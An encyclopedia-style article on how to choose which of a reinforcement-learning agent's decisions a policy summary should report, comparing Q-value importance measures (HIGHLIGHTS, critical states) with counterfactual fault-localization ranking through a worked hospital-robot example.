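# Selective explanations of learned policies: which of an agent's decisions a summary should report

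## Policies, action traces and selective explanations

A selective explanation of a learned policy is a short account of an artificial agent's behavior that reports only some of the agent's decisions. The agent may be a robot, a simulated car or a program that plays a video game. It makes a decision at every step, often thousands in a single run, and a person who has to supervise it or choose between it and another agent can look at only a few of them. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how to make such systems understandable to people, have proposed several ways of choosing those few, but they disagree about what makes a decision worth reporting.

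### States, actions and values

Most of this work takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state *s*, and chooses an action *a*. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward *r*. Designers use the reward to express what they want from the agent. For example, a chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end.

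A policy, written π, is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state. It may specify a single action, π(*s*) = *a*, or give each action a probability, π(*a*|*s*). In most current systems, the rule is encoded in the weights of a neural network, so people can't read it directly. The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set *S* of states, a set *A* of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future.

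Immediate reward is a poor guide to action, since a step that earns nothing now may be the only way to a large reward later. Many agents therefore estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action there and follows its policy afterwards:

Q^π(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

Here *r*₁ is the reward that follows the action, *r*₂ the one after that, and so on. E is the average over chance events, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. An agent that uses its Q-values to choose takes the action with the highest Q-value.

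It has to learn these numbers. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard rule, called Q-learning, by which an agent corrects its estimate after each step:

Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)]

The bracket holds the difference between the old estimate and a target computed from the reward and the best estimate in the new state *s*′. The agent moves its estimate a fraction α of the way to the target. For example, if the old estimate is 8.0, the immediate reward is 0, the best estimate in the next state is 9.0, α is 0.1 and γ is 1, the new estimate is 8.1. Q-values remain estimates however long training lasts, and a badly trained agent can have wrong ones without any outward sign, which is a concern for any method that uses them to choose what to show people.

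### A delivery robot

A hypothetical robot that carries medicines around a hospital illustrates these terms. It has three actions: Continue, Left and Right. Its designers give it a reward for a delivery, a small penalty for delay and a large penalty for a fall. One run takes 20 steps. The robot spends 17 of them in corridors and one each at a junction, the top of a staircase, and a place where a ramp and a lift lead to the same floor.

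| Situation | Steps | Q of Continue | Q of Left | Q of Right | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 17 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | Continue |
| Junction | 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 | Left |
| Top of stairs | 1 | −10 | 9.0 | 9.2 | Right |
| Ramp or lift | 1 | 8.5 (ramp) | 8.4 (lift) | 8.0 | Continue (ramp) |

In a corridor, the difference is only 0.2 because the robot needs just a moment to straighten up after a needless turn. At the junction, two of the three directions lead the wrong way. At the top of the stairs, Continue leads to a fall, while Left and Right lead to safety. At the last place, Continue takes the ramp, Left takes the lift and Right goes the long way round. The figures are round numbers chosen for comparison, and a real agent's estimates would vary from one stretch of corridor to the next.

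The trace of this run is the ordered list of all 20 of its state-action pairs, beginning with (corridor, Continue), (corridor, Continue). A trace contains much less information than a policy, which also specifies what the robot would do if a trolley blocked the corridor or someone had shut a fire door, neither of which happened on this run.

### Why a full trace serves a viewer badly

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, gave two reasons not to acquaint people with an agent by simply playing back what it did. The first is that much of what an agent meets is of no interest to anyone, as when a self-driving car is stuck in traffic for an hour. The second is that watching takes time, so people may give up early or stop paying attention, and then miss the states that matter. The robot's run shows the first problem on a small scale. Seventeen of its 20 pairs are the same corridor pair, so a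 viewer who picks a step at random has an 85% chance of seeing a corridor. The second problem becomes more important with longer records, since a car that makes ten decisions a second produces 36,000 pairs in an hour.

Psychologists have long studied the lapse of attention, which they call the vigilance decrement. People watching for occasional signals detect fewer of them as time goes on. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count this among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, and they list monitoring automated transit networks among the tasks that require sustained attention. In a review of research since 1948, Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that the first major laboratory studies found a robust decline after half an hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove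 the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which suggests that telling reviewers to concentrate won't solve the problem.

Researchers still disagree about what exactly declines. Observers may become worse at telling signals from background, become more reluctant to report a signal, or stop looking for a while. In one of the older experiments in Klein and Feltmate's review, observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one disc was a little larger than the others. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When such rows were more common, observers caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. A summary makes noteworthy moments common, so it ought to help viewers notice them, but it may also lead viewers to find significance in moments that have none. Unlike these observers, someone reviewing a trace can control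 the pace by pausing and rewinding, so their performance may well decline less.

Even a person with perfect attention could not review an agent's decision in every situation. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) point out in *Summarizing agent strategies* that the possible states of the world far outnumber what a person can manage. A self-driving car's decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and many sensor readings, and even a very experienced driver will never have considered many of the combinations, such as a tyre exploding on a nearby car. Some selection is therefore unavoidable, and even a full trace covers only the states that happened to occur while it was recorded.

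### The summarization problem

Amir and Amir put the task in formal terms. Given traces of an agent, choose a set

T = ⟨*t*₁, …, *t*ₖ⟩

of *k* trajectories, where each trajectory is a run of *l* consecutive states with the actions that the agent took in them:

⟨(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ), …, (*s*ᵢ₊ₗ₋₁, *a*ᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)⟩

The number *k* is the budget, which limits the time and effort a viewer needs to review the summary. The length *l* provides context, since a single state may mean little on its own. One second of film of a self-driving car, for example, shows hardly anything. In their experiment with an agent that played a version of Pac-Man, Amir and Amir set *k* to 5 and *l* to 40.

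For the delivery robot, take *k* = 2 and *l* = 3, so that the summary covers six of the 20 steps. A stretch of three steps can begin at any of 18 places, which leaves 120 ways to choose two stretches that do not overlap. The formal statement gives no basis for choosing among them. That requires another criterion, and nearly all the disagreements in this field are about which one to use. Amir and Amir mention three candidates: how much a different action would have changed the outcome, how varied the chosen states are, and how often the agent encounters them. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, starts from the first and measures it with the agent's Q-values.

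*Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) describes how the criterion for choosing which decisions to report can come from the agent or from people. A method may examine the agent's decision-making to find states where an action could lead to catastrophe or where the agent is unsure. Or it may draw on human judgement, for instance by asking many people to program their own strategies for the same task and noting which situations they thought worth distinguishing. Amir and colleagues want viewers to help steer the summary because different criteria may conflict.

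In their longer 2019 paper, Amir and colleagues list what they expect any good summary to need. It should cover the states likely to interest its users, be short enough to review, suit the user's purpose, and supply context, such as how likely each state is to arise. Without that context, a viewer whose summary of the robot's run shows only the junction and the staircase may think the robot spends most of its time near staircases. Selecting states gives viewers more information per minute but distorts their sense of how often each state occurs, unless the summary conveys this in some other way.

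Amir and Amir compare their summaries to the highlight videos that sports scouting agencies prepare. They note that such videos tend to show only successes, whereas a summary of an agent should include its behaviour in the chosen states whether it went well or badly.

### What "selective" means

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a work on agents that make plans, takes selectivity to mean that an explanation includes only relevant details and is in some sense minimal. This is a fair start, but it depends on what counts as relevant. Two older bodies of work, one in philosophy and one in psychology, offer more guidance on that question.

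David Lewis's *Causal Explanation* holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car. Each of these has its own causes, and the full history includes even the birth of the driver's grandmother. Causal histories are always too large for anyone to convey in full, so every answer to a why-question is partial. On Lewis's view, someone who blames the tyre does not contradict someone who blames the drink; they differ over which part of the history is salient for a particular inquiry. One inquirer may want the most remarkable part, another the part that somebody could put right, and another the least obvious discoverable part.

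On this account, selection needs no separate theory. Lewis thinks that a good explanation has the same merits as a good report on any large and complicated structure, such as Melbourne's rail and tram network. A report may be false, give too little information, repeat what its hearer already knows, cover the wrong part of the structure, or contain more than the hearer can handle. A complete trace of the robot's run contains more than the hearer can handle, and most of it is already familiar to anyone who knows that robots drive along corridors.

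Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) is a review that started from over 250 publications on explanation in the social sciences. One of its main findings is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and instead select one or two causes from a very large number. Miller cites a psychologist's diagram of a story about a fatal car accident. The story is a few paragraphs long but contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. People asked to explain the accident mention very few of them.

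John Stuart Mill thought that people's choice of which causes to cite in an explanation was, scientifically speaking, arbitrary. Miller sides with later writers who reply that people tend to choose alike. He reports that they favour, among other things, deliberate acts, abnormal events, and whatever distinguishes the actual outcome from the one the questioner had in mind. If that is right, designers can predict some of what viewers want to know without asking each of them. But most of the evidence comes from stories about people and everyday mishaps. To apply it to machines, Miller relies on other researchers' argument that because people ascribe human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect the same sort of explanation from them. That argument is plausible, but it is not yet backed by results about summaries of policies.

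Miller and Lewis disagree about truth and persuasion. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation might be better when the aim is to win a person's trust. Lewis denies that telling people what they hope to hear has any merit, even merit that could be weighed against its falsehood. The disagreement is relevant to summaries because a selection can mislead even when every item in it is accurate. For example, five well-chosen clips of a mediocre agent might make it look excellent.

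### Whether a summary is an explanation

Some researchers who build policy summaries do not claim that the summaries explain anything. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, cite Miller's definition, on which an explanation is causal and answers a why-question, and call their own product a non-causal description of the agent's global behaviour. They are right by that definition, since a clip of the robot turning left at the junction shows what it does there but not why. Miller also holds that even extracting a causal chain and displaying it to someone does not necessarily amount to explaining.

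Lewis's account is more permissive. He extends it from single events to kinds of event, so that explaining why struck matches light means giving information about what the causal histories of such lightings have in common. He also requires very little for something to count as "some information". A doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" still conveys a little, because the remark rules out a few hypotheses, such as that the opium is inert and somebody secretly administers a real drug. A set of state-action pairs is at least as informative, since it shows what sort of situation precedes each action and rules out many guesses about the rule that connects them. If viewers also know that a method chose these states because the agent's Q-values differed widely there, they can learn about one of the causes of the agent's behavior from the choice of states.

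Whether a clip of the robot explains anything depends on what someone wants explained. If they want to know why the medicines arrived, the left turn at the junction is one of the causes, and singling it out is selecting from a causal history in the way Lewis describes. If they want to know why the robot turned left, reporting the turn only repeats the fact, and an explanation would have to go into the robot's sensors, its estimates or its training. The same clip can therefore be a partial explanation of a result and only a description of a policy. "Selective explanation" in the broad sense covers both, which does little harm as long as nobody mistakes a record of what an agent does for an account of why it does it.

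Explaining one action is also different from describing a whole policy. Amir and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation gives the agent's reasons, after the fact, for prescribing a particular drug to a particular patient. A global summary shows patients in various conditions and the treatment the agent would assign to each, so that a clinician can form expectations in advance. Saulières adds an intermediate target, a particular sequence of interactions, which suits someone who wants to know why a single run succeeded or failed. Summaries are a small part of the literature. Among work published up to 2024, Saulières counts 13 papers that summarize a policy by sequences and 8 that use critical states, compared with 88 that replace the policy with a readable form, such as a decision tree, or build it in one.

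Selecting states is also different from selecting input features. At the top of the stairs, the robot's inputs may include a floor sensor reading, a camera image, its position on a map and its battery charge. A feature method such as SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the output, might show that the floor sensor accounts for most of the choice of Right, but the user must first choose which step to explain. Amir and colleagues (2019) criticise methods that highlight the parts of the screen a game-playing agent relies on because these methods do not select which behaviours to show, so users must search for the informative moments themselves. The two kinds of selection can be combined by using a summary method to select the staircase and then a feature method to identify the floor sensor.

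### Five answers

There are five main ways to choose which decisions a summary reports. The first is to report the states where the choice of action matters most according to the agent's own value estimates. The second is to replace a decision with a simple substitute, let the run continue, and report the decision if the result changes. The third is to treat the summary as a set of examples to learn from and report the state-action pairs that best help a viewer predict what the agent does elsewhere, which may include an ordinary step along a corridor. The fourth is to report what the viewer would not have expected or has asked about. Someone who assumed that hospital robots use lifts would want to see the robot choose the ramp, even though its value estimates for the two differ by only 0.1. The fifth is to describe patterns, such as the robot driving straight along corridors and turning aside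 at the top of a staircase, in which case the summary need not include any single moment.

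## Selecting states by the agent's own value estimates

The simplest way to choose which states to report is to rank them by how much the agent's Q-values for the available actions differ, and report those with the largest differences. Many agents already compute these values. The larger the difference, the more a wrong action would reduce the agent's estimated return, so the choice of action hardly matters when the values are nearly equal.

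### The case for large differences

A passenger may hear that a self-driving car has covered a million miles without an accident. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* that she still can't tell which situations the car can't handle, and may find out too late to recover. On an empty highway, it makes no real difference whether the car holds its speed or slows a little, but when the vehicle in front slams on its brakes, the car has to slow down at once. They think that in many tasks the outcome is similar in most states whatever the robot does, and that someone who has seen how it acts in the few remaining states knows the essence of its policy.

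They also argue by cases that these few states are enough for a supervisor who can take over the controls. If she doesn't consider a situation critical, she doesn't care what the robot does in it. If she and the policy both treat it as critical, she has already seen and approved what the robot does in such situations. If only she treats it as critical, she should take control immediately. The argument is valid, but it assumes that she can tell from a handful of examples whether the policy treats a new situation as critical.

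Ranking by Q-values also takes little extra work, because it requires no survey of human opinion, no model of what the viewer already knows, and no extra runs in which someone interferes with the agent's actions.

### A measure borrowed from teaching

The measure is about two decades older than its use in policy summaries. Saulières credits it to a dissertation by Clouse (1996), *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, about learners that can ask a teacher for advice. Clouse used the difference between a learner's highest and lowest Q-values to approximate its confidence. A small difference suggested low confidence about which action was better, so the learner asked for advice.

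Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, computed the same difference from the Q-values of a fully trained teacher:

I(*s*) = max Q(*s*, *a*) − min Q(*s*, *a*)

where the maximum and minimum are over the actions available in *s*. This changes what a small difference means. A novice's Q-values may be close together because it has not yet learned to tell the actions apart, whereas an expert's are close together because the actions really are about equally good. Torrey and Taylor therefore thought that the number was a better indicator of importance in a trained teacher than of confidence in a learner.

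Their problem closely resembles summarizing a policy. A teacher watches another agent learn and may give advice only a fixed number of times. In their Pac-Man experiments the limit was 1,000, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. The teacher could give its advice in the first 1,000 states or save it for states whose importance exceeded a threshold. When teacher and learner used the same algorithm and the same description of the game, saving the advice worked slightly but consistently better. Advising only when the learner was about to make a mistake in an important state worked better still, but it required the learner to announce each move in advance.

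VIPER, a method that trains decision trees to copy a neural network, uses a related measure. As Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describe it in their survey, VIPER picks training examples by the value of the state minus the lowest Q-value there. For an agent that always takes its best action, the value of the state equals the highest Q-value, so the two measures are the same.

These precedents only partly support the measure. The learner and the decision tree both have to act, so it makes sense to focus their training on states where errors would do the most harm. A person watching a summary usually doesn't have to play the game. The argument for showing her the same states depends on a different claim, that an agent's quality is easiest to judge where it could have done badly.

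### HIGHLIGHTS step by step

Amir and Amir applied the measure to summaries in HIGHLIGHTS. Their algorithm runs the agent in simulation and evaluates each state once, as it occurs. It keeps a list of the *l* most recent state-action pairs and a priority queue of up to *k* clips, which removes the least important clip first.

At every step, the algorithm computes I(*s*) from the agent's Q-values. If the queue has room, it adds the state. If the queue is full, it replaces the least important clip only if the new state is more important. The algorithm waits a set number of steps before copying the list into the new clip, so that viewers also see what happened next. In Amir and Amir's experiments, *l* was 40 and the wait was ten steps, so each clip contained the important state, the 29 states before it, and the ten after it.

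After accepting a state, HIGHLIGHTS skips a set number of states, 50 in Amir and Amir's study, to keep the clips from overlapping. For each summary, they ran 50 simulated games and kept five clips totaling 200 states. Handling states as they arrive takes less time and memory than storing every game and searching the records afterwards, and a designer could build the procedure into the agent's training with no added overhead.

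The delivery robot example shows how these rules interact. Suppose the robot reaches the junction at step 6, the top of the stairs at step 12 and the ramp at step 17. The settings are scaled down to two clips of three states each, with one state after the important one, and the algorithm waits until the third step after an accepted state before considering another. In the first run, corridor states at steps 1 and 4 fill the empty queue. The algorithm skips the junction because it comes only two steps after step 4. The top of the stairs, with an importance of 19.2, then replaces one corridor state, and the ramp, with an importance of 0.5, replaces the other.

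In the second run, the junction scores 3 and replaces the ramp. Six steps later the robot reaches the staircase again, and this second visit replaces the junction. The summary now consists of two clips of the same staircase, and no further run will change it. Running more simulations corrected the accidental omission of the junction, but it also gave the highest-scoring situation more chances to fill the summary.

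Amir and Amir designed a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to prevent this. When a new state arrives, the algorithm finds the most similar state already in the summary and replaces it only if the new state is more important. The algorithm would then compare the second visit to the staircase with the first, reject the second because it is no more important, and keep the junction in the summary.

This works only if the algorithm has a sensible measure of similarity. If the measure rated the junction as more similar to the staircase than to the ramp or a corridor, the junction's 3 would be compared with 19.2, and the junction would never appear. Amir and Amir assume that designers can supply a suitable distance. They suggest the ordinary geometric distance between lists of features, which is harder to apply when each state is a camera image than when someone has already chosen the features. The variant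 can also keep a dull clip permanently if nothing more important resembles it.

HIGHLIGHTS is still a standard point of comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025), a paper on written summaries of policies, uses it as the baseline in a user study.

### Critical states

The method of Huang and colleagues appeared in the same year as HIGHLIGHTS. They describe a critical state as one in which a small number of actions have high Q-values and most have mediocre or low ones, and they offer two ways to make this precise. One uses the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. A state is critical if

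H(π(·|*s*)) < *t*

where *t* is a threshold and H is the entropy, −Σ π(*a*|*s*) log π(*a*|*s*), which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action. With three actions it can't exceed log 3, or about 1.10, which it reaches when all three are equally likely.

The other definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if

max Q(*s*, *a*) − mean Q(*s*, *a*) > *t*

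with the mean taken over all the actions. That mean is what the agent could expect if it picked one action at random and then returned to its policy, so the difference is the cost of a random choice compared with the best one.

Entropy is uninformative for many agents. Ordinary training may produce a policy that takes the same action every time it meets a given state, even if the alternatives are almost as good. A robot that always drives straight along corridors has zero entropy there, just as it does at the top of the stairs, and every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which pays the agent for variety as well as for results. It maximizes

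E[Σ γ^t (*r*ₜ + α H(π(·|*s*ₜ)))]

where *t* now counts time steps and α determines how much randomness is worth compared with reward. An agent trained in this way does best to vary its actions wherever variety costs little and to act purposefully where a wrong move is expensive, so low entropy becomes evidence of high stakes.

Even with such training, Huang and colleagues found the definition based on Q-values more reliable, because a policy can collect the bonus for randomness without behaving more variably. They give action clipping as an example. If a simulator accepts steering commands between −1 and 1 and treats anything larger as 1, a policy can spread its commands widely above 1 while the car turns equally sharply each time. The entropy of the commands is then high, so a critical state may go undetected.

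To build a summary, they recorded 10,000 time steps of driving in a simulator and kept the 10% with the highest scores. They grouped these 1,000 states into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. They measured similarity by the activity of the policy network's last hidden layer, so they did not have to design a distance measure by hand. If the network fails to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post, states with either may fall in the same cluster, and a viewer would then see only one of them. The clustering also adds variety only within the top tenth of states, whereas HIGHLIGHTS-DIV can retain a state of quite low importance.

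The two methods also use different cut-offs. HIGHLIGHTS only needs to rank states, but a fixed threshold *t* has to suit the scale of an agent's Q-values. Torrey and Taylor found that the range of importance values differed for each of their teachers, and they tried ten thresholds across each range.

### Scoring the delivery robot

Besides subtracting the lowest Q-value or the mean, a method can subtract the second-highest. *I Don't Think So* (2021), a study of how to compare two agents, uses this version for its HIGHLIGHTS baseline and attributes it to Huber and colleagues. The three formulas give the robot's situations these scores:

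| Situation | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus mean | Highest minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.2 |
| Junction | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Top of stairs | 19.2 | 6.47 | 0.2 |
| Ramp or lift | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The staircase is the most important place on the route by either of the first two measures. By the third, the junction comes first and the staircase ties with an ordinary corridor, because the staircase has two good actions, Left and Right, and the junction has only one.

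The junction is also the most critical state by entropy. Suppose the designers train the robot with the bonus for randomness, α is 1, and the robot learns the same Q-values as before. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), and its entropy is 1.09 in a corridor, 1.08 at the ramp, 0.69 at the staircase and 0.37 at the junction. The staircase looks less critical than the junction because the robot goes left there almost as often as right. The two definitions therefore identify different states as the most critical, although Huang and colleagues present them as versions of the same idea.

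### Actions that no agent would take

Amir and Amir raise an objection to their own measure. When there are many actions, a trained agent will never consider the worst one, so it makes little sense for that action to determine the state's importance. The staircase, for example, scores 19.2 entirely because of an action that any competent robot ignores.

The problem grows with the number of actions, because adding an action can widen the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values but never narrow it. In a Pac-Man maze, where walls block some moves, a crossing can therefore score higher than a corridor partly because it has more exits. Huang and colleagues divided the steering of their simulated car into 200 possible actions. At highway speed, at least one of these is likely to be terrible at almost any moment, so the highest-minus-lowest measure could rate nearly all driving as important.

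To remedy this, Amir and Amir suggest using either the variance of the Q-values or regret, which is how much worse an action is than the best one. Variance would not help in the robot example because it squares each deviation from the mean. It gives the staircase about 81 and the junction 2, a ratio of roughly 40 to 1, compared with about 6 to 1 under the original measure.

Subtracting the mean works better when there are many actions. In a state with 200 actions, of which 199 are worth 9 and one is worth −10, the highest-minus-lowest measure gives 19, while the highest minus the mean is only about 0.1. If instead one action is worth 9 and the other 199 are worth −10, the first measure still gives 19, but the second rises to 18.9. Huang and colleagues' formula can thus distinguish a state with one bad action from a state with only one good action. With just three actions, as at the staircase,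 a single bad one still lowers the mean a lot.

Subtracting the second-best Q-value removes the worst action from the calculation, but it makes the score too low when the two best actions have nearly the same effect. Among 200 steering angles, the second-best is usually right next to the best, so the difference is tiny even when the car is about to hit something. The robot's staircase has the same problem. If a single Turn action replaced Left and Right, the score there would be about 19 instead of 0.2, although the danger would be the same.

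The best formula depends on the summary's purpose. A hospital manager who wants to know whether the robot will fall downstairs should see the staircase, even if the right choice there is obvious to a trained robot. The junction is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how the robot picks a route. The definition of importance also differs between environments because the possible actions differ, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes.

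### Decisions that take many steps

All the measures based on Q-values concern a single step. Because a Q-value assumes that the agent returns to its policy after the action, a gap shows only the value lost by one lapse, such as the 0.2 for a needless turn in a corridor. If the robot drifted into the wrong wing of the hospital over 30 steps, the detour might lose a lot of value even if no single step had a large gap.

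*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that, in a version of Pac-Man where the agent should eat ordinary food and avoid the ghost, the measure selected states with Pac-Man directly next to food. The measure worked as intended, since eating and moving away have very different values. But such states are not necessarily good examples of what the agent should aim for, and a viewer who saw only them would learn little about how the agent reached them. HIGHLIGHTS includes the preceding states in each clip, which helps if the approach is short enough to fit. Amir and Amir also propose computing importance for a whole stretch of behaviour rather than for a single state.

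Milani and colleagues make the broader criticism that measures of this kind tend to select extreme behaviour, in states where some actions are far worse than the best one. They consider this useful for high-stakes applications but unhelpful for understanding how the agent's behaviours fit together, especially in complex environments where the chosen clips may be far apart in time.

### Agents that misjudge the stakes

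The most serious objection is that the agent's own Q-values may be wrong. A robot that never fell during training might estimate the value of Continue at the top of the stairs at 9.3, slightly above Left and Right, and so drive over the edge. Because its highest and lowest estimates there differ by only 0.3, the staircase would rank below the choice between ramp and lift. A summary based on these estimates would omit the one decision that shows the robot should not be used.

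Torrey and Taylor avoided this problem by using a trained teacher's Q-values, but HIGHLIGHTS uses those of whichever agent it summarizes, good or bad. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives some idea of how much this matters. In one Pac-Man condition, an expert chose when to correct a learner from the gaps in the expert's own Q-values. In others, the learner decided when to ask for help. After 200 training games, learners corrected when the expert chose averaged about 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 for the next best strategy.

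Some learners asked for help when the gap between their own Q-values was large, on the theory that the state was important. Others asked when the gap was small, on Clouse's theory that they were uncertain. The researchers found no significant difference between the results of these nearly opposite rules, which suggests that an inexperienced agent's Q-value gaps contain little information about which states are important.

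Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognize states that people would find important. They propose measuring importance without relying solely on the agent being summarized, for example by aggregating the values of several agents. If the robot's values were aggregated with those of other robots that had learned about stairs, the staircase would rank higher, and the summary would show the first robot driving off the edge.

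Huang and colleagues instead think viewers should see the misjudgement. They imagine a self-driving car whose critical states include stopping at an empty crosswalk. One potential user sees that this is wrong and declines to ride. Another is willing to ride but notices that none of the examples shows a pedestrian crossing where there is no crosswalk, and is ready to take over if one appears. In the researchers' view, a policy that gets its critical states wrong has probably failed to learn something fundamental about the task. They leave open whether people should distrust such a policy even if it performs very well in training, but suspect that people should, because the policy will probably fail in situations its training did not cover.

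That reply is convincing for errors that appear in the summary, such as the empty crosswalk, but weaker for omissions, such as the robot's staircase. To notice the missing staircase, viewers have to know that hospitals have dangerous staircases, remember to look for one, and conclude that it was left out because the robot doesn't treat it as critical, not because the summary ran out of room. Huang and colleagues concede that their method places a considerable mental burden on users, who need to know the task well and generalize correctly from the examples.

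A designer who has a well-trained agent for comparison could combine the two replies by listing the states where that agent's Q-values differ widely between actions and those of the agent under review do not. This would find the staircase directly, but the designer may prefer to use the well-trained agent instead of the one under review.

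## Selecting decisions by replacing them and watching the result

Someone who doubts an agent's own estimates can instead replace its decisions and watch the result. If replacing a decision changes the result, that decision belongs in the summary, regardless of how important the agent estimated it to be.

The hospital robot that misjudges the staircase shows the appeal of testing decisions by replacing them. A ranking by the robot's Q-values leaves out its decision at the staircase. But if a tester makes the simulated robot turn there instead of driving on, the medicines arrive, and this result doesn't depend on the robot's estimates being accurate.

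The test also fits a common idea of causation, which McNamee and Chockler (2021) take from David Hume and David Lewis in *Causal policy ranking*. On this view, one event causes another if it comes first and the other would not have happened without it. McNamee and Chockler treat the agent's decision as the cause and success as the effect.

This method also works on an agent that has no Q-values or whose maker keeps them secret, because the tester only has to run the agent and override its actions.

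### Treating decisions like lines of code

Pouget, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, built a ranking method on this idea by adapting spectrum-based fault localization, a technique for finding bugs. Programmers run a program on many tests and record which statements each test executed and whether it passed. A statement executed mainly in failing tests is suspicious, and programmers inspect the most suspicious statements first. Pouget and colleagues replaced statements with states and tests with runs of the agent.

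The user has to supply a default action and a pass condition. The default action replaces the agent's own choice. It can be anything from one fixed action to a whole policy, and in the main experiments it was to repeat the previous action. The pass condition divides runs into successes and failures. For example, a run might pass if the agent reaches its destination, or if it earns at least three-quarters of the maximum reward.

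Even 20 states have more than a million subsets, so the algorithm samples combinations of states instead of trying the default in every possible one. The first time the agent enters a state in a run, the algorithm imposes the default with a fixed probability, the mutation rate, and otherwise lets the agent choose its own action. If the agent returns to that state later in the run, the algorithm repeats its earlier choice. At the end, the algorithm marks the run as a pass or a fail.

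Pouget and colleagues used a mutation rate of 0.2 in MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes, and in Atari video games. They used 0.4 in CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. If the rate is too high, nearly every run fails, and if it is too low, many states never receive the default. They made 5,000 runs each for MiniGrid and CartPole.

They also set the pass condition so that roughly as many runs passed as failed, which can make it very easy to meet. In the game Q*bert, a run passed with 75 points, although the trained agent averaged 7,620 and random play about 100. They concede that a decision won't count as important if it matters only after the agent has met the condition.

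The method provides little information about a state that comes up only once, and video game screens rarely repeat exactly. Pouget and colleagues therefore group similar states and score the groups, a step they call state abstraction. For Atari games, they shrank each screen to 18 by 14 pixels in a few shades of grey. For CartPole, they rounded the measurements and dropped the signs, so a pole leaning left counts as the same state as one leaning right. Even so, 75% of the states the agent later visited in Boxing had never come up in the test runs, and such states get the lowest possible score.

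### The Ochiai score

Pouget and colleagues tried four formulas from fault localization. One of them, the Ochiai score, takes its name from the author of a 1957 study of where sole-like fishes live around Japan. Applied to policies, it is

Ochiai(*s*) = *F*_d / √(*F* × *D*)

where *D* is the number of runs in which the agent took the default in state *s*, *F*_d is how many of those failed, and *F* is the number of all failing runs that visited *s*.

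Suppose a tester runs the delivery robot 100 times and the medicines fail to arrive in 30 runs. Every run passes the top of the stairs and a certain spot halfway along a corridor. The default is to repeat the last action.

| Place | Default taken, run failed | Default taken, run passed | Own action kept, run failed | Own action kept, run passed | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of stairs | 18 | 2 | 12 | 68 | 18/√(30×20) ≈ 0.73 |
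| Mid-corridor | 6 | 14 | 24 | 56 | 6/√(30×20) ≈ 0.24 |

At the stairs, repeating the last action usually means driving over the edge. In the two runs that passed, the robot happened to be turning as it arrived. In mid-corridor, repeating the last action means driving straight on, which the robot would have done anyway, so the six failures there are a coincidence. Six in 20 is the same 30% failure rate as across all the runs. The mid-corridor decision still scores 0.24, so a single Ochiai score means little unless it is compared with others from the same runs.

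These figures count taking the default as "executing" the suspect item, as the analogy with faulty code requires. Pouget and colleagues do the reverse, using "executed" for runs in which the agent kept its own action. Following their labels literally would give the staircase 0.24 and the corridor 0.49, which reverses the ranking. Their results are sensible, so this is probably a notation error, but anyone reproducing the method should check their published code.

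The pass condition can decide whether a state appears in a summary. If the robot drives straight on at the junction, it takes a detour and arrives late. Suppose it takes this default action in 20 runs. If a run passes as long as the medicines arrive, six of the 20 fail, which is again the overall rate, and the junction scores 0.24, no more than a corridor. If the medicines have to arrive on time, the other 14 runs fail as well. This raises the total number of failures to 44 and the junction's score to 20/√(44×20) ≈ 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the stairs. A manager who cares about punctuality would therefore get a different summary of the same robot from one who cares only about breakages.

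In the real experiments, the scores mostly matched common sense. CartPole decisions scored higher when the pole was close to falling, although the pole was upright most of the time. In MiniGrid, places where the agent had to turn scored higher than places where it went straight.

### Pruned policies

There is no independent list of important decisions to check such a ranking against. Pouget and colleagues instead test it by building pruned policies, which keep the agent's actions in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. They start with the default in every state, restore the agent's actions from the top of the ranking down, and measure how quickly the reward recovers. For comparison, they do the same with a random ranking and with one that puts the most frequently visited states first. In some environments, restoring the agent's actions in fewer than half of the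 states recovered most of the reward.

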